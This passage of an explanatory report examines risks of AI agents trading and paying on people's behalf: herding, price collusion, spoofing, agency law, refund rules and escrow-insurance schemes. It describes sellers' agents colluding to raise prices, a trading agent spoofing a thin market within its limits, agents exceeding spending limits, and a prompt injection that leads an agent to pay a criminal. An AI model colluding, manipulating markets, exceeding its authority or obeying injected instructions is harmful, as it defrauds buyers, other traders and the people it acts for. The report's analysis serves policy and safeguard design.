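All of this evidence comes from experiments. *Agentic Trading* notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents affect a market. For an observed case, Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. The crash shows that automated traders can all act the same way at once, but the programs involved were conventional algorithms, so it doesn't show that language models will do the same.

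The remedies have to cover many agents at once. Mao and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, and rules requiring operators of large fleets to use a variety of models. Ross and colleagues' results cast doubt on requiring variety, because models from different developers were often just as correlated, and mixing them doesn't help when they all read the same false story. A broker that hosts all 1,000 agents could instead cap their combined sales of the token, much like a shared budget ceiling, but the cap wouldn't cover sales through other brokers.

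### Collusion and manipulation

Sellers' agents can also harm buyers by colluding on prices, and even a budget ceiling of zero would not stop them, because colluding requires no spending. Suppose the company that buys 40,000 database queries a day has three suppliers, each using an agent to set its price. Each agent finds that when it cuts its price, the others follow, so all three settle at 1.1 cents a query instead of 1 cent. The company's daily bill rises from $400 to $440, which is below the $460 that would alert a person. The extra $40 a day adds up to $14,600 a year.

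*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) cites research by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, and by Lin and colleagues, on collusion among language models that set prices in simulated markets. These simulations show that such agents can collude, but not how often real sellers' agents do. Mao and colleagues add that agents could coordinate in ordinary language, which may be harder to detect than a fixed signal between trading programs.

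An agent can also manipulate a market while staying within its mandate. Suppose an agent with the $10,000 trading mandate holds a thinly traded share. It places several $1,000 orders to buy more, which makes demand look strong and raises the price, then sells its holding and cancels the orders. Regulators call this spoofing and prohibit it, but each order satisfies the mandate's limits. Mao and colleagues cite work suggesting that trading agents can develop similar behaviour when they are instructed only to make a profit.

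Unlike herding, spoofing leaves evidence in a single account. A program that checks the agent's orders could flag repeated cancellations just after a sale on the other side of the market. Limits on a single agent can therefore prevent some harm to others, as long as they cover how the agent trades as well as how much it spends.

### Random traders in an orderly market

A well-known result also suggests that simple limits on each trader can produce good outcomes for everyone. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a laboratory market with programs that chose prices at random. The market was a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post offers, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Each buyer had a value for the goods and each seller had a cost.

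Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Suppose one buyer values an item at $10 and another at $5, while one seller's cost is $3 and another's is $9. The largest possible gain is $7, which occurs when the $10 buyer trades with the $3 seller. If the $5 buyer bought from the $9 seller, the trade would destroy $4 of value.

In one version of Gode and Sunder's experiment, the trading programs could make losing trades. In another, a buyer could never bid more than its value and a seller could never ask for less than its cost. This restriction was enough to raise efficiency close to 100 per cent, even though the programs didn't learn, plan or try to make money. It blocks trades that destroy value, and buyers with high values can bid more, so they tend to buy first. Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency came largely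 from the auction's structure rather than the traders' intelligence.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, objected that the programs' prices depend on the shape of supply and demand. If every seller's cost is $50 and there are more sellers than buyers, competition should bring the price down to about $50. But sellers that choose prices randomly will ask for anything from $50 upwards, so the average price will be higher. Cliff and Bruten showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, average prices can differ significantly from the theoretical level, by an amount predictable from probability theory. They also built traders with a very simple form of learning, whose results were closer to those of people.

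This objection is more about prices than efficiency. The goods may still go to the people who value them most, but buyers pay more than they would in a competitive market. An almost perfectly efficient market can therefore leave one side badly off, so efficiency alone doesn't show who bears a loss.

*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* later replicated the result but found that it also depended on a subtle assumption about the auction's rules. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, writes that some market outcomes are robust while others are sensitive to traders' intelligence. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee good prices either. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, double auctions with language models converged on the competitive outcome less well than auctions with people.

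Gode and Sunder's result also gives little support to spending limits, because their "budget constraint" stops a buyer from paying more than an item is worth to that buyer, rather than capping what the buyer spends. A $2,000 ceiling lets the Tokyo agent pay $1,800 for a ticket when an equivalent one costs $1,200. To apply their rule, the enforcement point would need the value of each purchase to the principal. The researchers assigned those values in their experiment, but nobody can assign a reliable value to a share or a small digital token.

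The random traders also made their mistakes independently, so their errors tended to cancel out. But the 1,000 agents selling the token all made the same choice for the same reason. Gode and Sunder therefore show that unintelligent traders can do well under the right rules, but not that traders whose mistakes are correlated can.

### When a private limit doesn't bind a seller

If an agent exceeds its authority in a single purchase, the loss falls on someone identifiable, and the principal may have to pay for it. American agency law, which covers people who act for others, has a doctrine called apparent authority. If a principal's conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that an agent has authority, the agent's act can bind the principal even if the principal had privately forbidden it.

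Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to spend at most $2,000 per order but doesn't enforce the limit. For months, the agent places $5,000 orders with one supplier and the company pays for them. If the company then refuses to pay for an order, the supplier can argue that it reasonably relied on the earlier payments. That argument would be much weaker if the company had sent the supplier a mandate showing the $2,000 limit. Principals therefore have a legal reason to show sellers their limits, as well as a practical reason to enforce them.

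*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes verifiable records of delegation partly for this purpose, because a seller who can check an agent's authority needs to rely less on appearances. It also notes uncertainty about how courts will adapt agency law to AI. Traditional doctrine assumes that the agent is a legal person, and software isn't one. A court might instead treat the software as the principal's tool, so its orders would count as the principal's own. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, already allows software to form a contract without a person reviewing it.

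Some legal scholars think existing commercial practices can handle most mistakes by AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) calls undesired transactions the "errant agent problem" and judges current practices to be robust. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that shops and websites will refuse to deal with agents that cause too many returns and chargebacks, which gives the AI company behind them a strong incentive to reduce errors.

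This argument works best for ordinary shopping, not for irreversible payments and trades. Returns and chargebacks also shift the loss to someone else rather than remove it. If an agent orders the wrong suitcase and the customer gets a refund, the shop may have to pay for delivery both ways even though it did nothing wrong.

A principal who has to pay might try to recover the money from whoever made the agent. Mao and colleagues point out that responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the makers of its software and tools, and the business that deployed it. Gong describes a chain of delegation in which each component may rely on services somebody else controls. When nobody clearly bears the loss, each company has less reason to spend money preventing it.

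### Mistaken payments under US, UK and EU rules

Payment rules separately determine whether the bank must refund its customer, which usually depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. Legislators and regulators wrote these rules with human customers in mind, so the last two rows of the table are likely readings, not settled law.

| What happened | US debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) | US credit card (Regulation Z) | UK and EU payment services rules |
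|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen card | Unauthorised; the customer's share starts at up to $50 and can rise if they report it late | Unauthorised; the customer pays at most $50 | Unauthorised; the bank refunds all but £35 or €50 at most, unless the customer was dishonest or grossly negligent |
| The customer's agent made a poor purchase within its limits | Probably authorised | Probably authorised | Probably authorised |
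| The agent exceeded a limit that only the customer knew about | Probably the customer's loss, because the customer gave the agent access | Depends partly on whether the agent had apparent authority | Depends on what consent the customer gave under the agreement with the bank |

Under Regulation E, a customer who gives a relative a debit card is fully liable if the relative spends more than agreed, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A court could apply the same reasoning to software, though the rule refers to a "person". Regulation E protects only consumers, so a company with an AI purchasing agent can't rely on it.

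Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose a hidden instruction gets the Tokyo agent to send $1,900 to a criminal. The customer could plausibly argue that the criminal, without authority, used the agent to initiate the payment. The bank could reply, also plausibly, that the customer chose to give the agent access and that the agent sent the payment.

In *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, a note for the law firm Sheppard Mullin, Earp-Thomas (2026) expects similar disputes over honest mistakes. If an agent misunderstands a preference and buys a more expensive product, the customer may call the charge unauthorised while the bank and the merchant call it valid. Earp-Thomas also asks whether a customer is bound by a website's terms when only the agent clicked "I agree".

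UK and EU rules may offer another route to a refund. A customer can ask for the money back within eight weeks if the merchant initiated the payment, as with many card payments, the customer's authorisation didn't state the exact amount, and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. A mandate for "up to $2,000" doesn't state an exact amount, but the bank could argue that a customer who set that limit should have expected to pay as much as $2,000. It could also point out that the agent approved an exact price at checkout.

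The UK also requires banks to reimburse many victims of fraud who approved a bank transfer themselves, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers people whom a criminal has deceived, but it is unclear whether a customer qualifies if the criminal deceived only their agent. The scheme doesn't cover card or stablecoin payments.

### What a signed mandate proves

UK and EU rules generally require the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, and a record that someone used the customer's card isn't always enough. A signed mandate gives the bank stronger proof. If the signature is valid and the customer controlled the key, the mandate shows that the customer approved particular limits, and a matching checkout record shows that the payment fell within them.

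The mandate can therefore help either side in a dispute. If the ceiling was $2,000, the mandate supports the customer when the charge was $2,400, but it supports the bank and the airline when the agent paid $1,800 for a ticket available elsewhere for $1,200. It doesn't prove that the customer understood what they signed, that the agent had accurate information, or that the goods arrived.

How well a mandate serves as notice also depends on who can read it. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, explain that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent splits the agent's final record in two, sending the payment details to the payment network and the checkout details to the merchant. A merchant that never sees the spending ceiling may still be able to argue that it relied on the agent's apparent authority. The payment network then has to enforce the ceiling.

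Verifiable Intent and Google's AP2 establish what the customer authorised. As Hua and colleagues note, neither protocol defines escrow, collateral or reimbursement, so there can be losses that nobody is obliged to cover, even when the record of authorisation is perfect.

### Escrow, insurance and the price of risk

To fill this gap, Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, the collateral and underwriting scheme mentioned earlier as a way to cap losses. It separates the fee for an agent's work from the money the agent handles. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator decides whether the agent did the job. Escrow is enough for a task such as writing a report, where the customer risks only the fee.

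Escrow can't protect money that the agent must use before anyone can judge the result. For these jobs, the proposal relies on the underwriter. In Hua and colleagues' example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The customer and the agent's provider sign an agreement that states the task, the deadline and a $2 fee, which goes into escrow.
2. The underwriter offers cover for a 20-cent premium and requires $1 of collateral from the provider.
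3. The customer pays the premium, and the provider deposits the collateral.
4. The customer releases the $10, and the agent makes the exchange and submits a receipt.
5. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. If the agent succeeded, the provider receives the fee and recovers the collateral. If a failure covered by the policy occurred, the customer can claim for the loss up to the policy's limit.

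If the customer declines cover, or the provider refuses to post collateral, the customer must explicitly accept the full risk before the job can continue. If the agent loses the entire $10, the underwriter pays $9 after taking the $1 collateral. With a 20-cent premium, the underwriter therefore breaks even if about one job in 45 fails this way.

The evaluator can enforce only the terms of the agreement. If the agreement requires a ticket to Tokyo for less than $2,000, an overpriced $1,800 ticket passes, and the customer has no claim. An agreement that guaranteed a fare close to the cheapest would cover this loss, but the evaluator would need the same independent fare comparison that a payment check needs.

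The scheme also depends on pricing the risk accurately. Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 per cent. When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged a premium equal to its expected loss, customers bought cover for 45 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. They conclude that premiums need a margin above the expected loss. Premiums without a margin should break even on average, so the debt could be bad luck in one simulated run, but they leave the underwriter nothing to cover such a shortfall. With a 10 per cent margin, the underwriter finished $3,419 ahead. When the premium was twice the expected loss, customers bought cover for only 13 per cent of jobs, and their losses fell by 24 per cent.

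Mistakes about risk were much more expensive. When the underwriter missed all of the risk, its pricing formula set the premium at zero. Customers took cover for 82 per cent of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483. High demand for insurance can therefore mean it is too cheap. Some of Hua's co-authors work for companies building agent-payment systems. Chandler Fang, who founded one of those companies, told Lichtenberg that the financial system must currently pass all liability back to a person.

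The simulation also assumes that failures are independent, although the evidence on herding suggests they may not be. Suppose an underwriter insures 1,000 agents for $2,000 each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything in a given month. The expected payout is $20,000 a month, and if the failures are independent, the actual payout will rarely exceed $40,000. If the agents share a flaw that makes them all fail together, the expected payout is the same, but in one month out of 100 the underwriter owes $2 million. At a 10 per cent margin, that is more than seven years of premiums. The underwriter would need to hold far larger reserves or charge a higher price, and it can't work out which without knowing how often agents fail together.

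The proposed cover also pays only the customer who hired the agent. The token owner who lost $25,000 when 1,000 agents sold at once had no agreement with any of them. Even if the principals had liability insurance, the owner would have to show that a particular principal was legally responsible. Each principal could reply that selling $2,000 of tokens was lawful and that the price would have fallen just as far without that sale.
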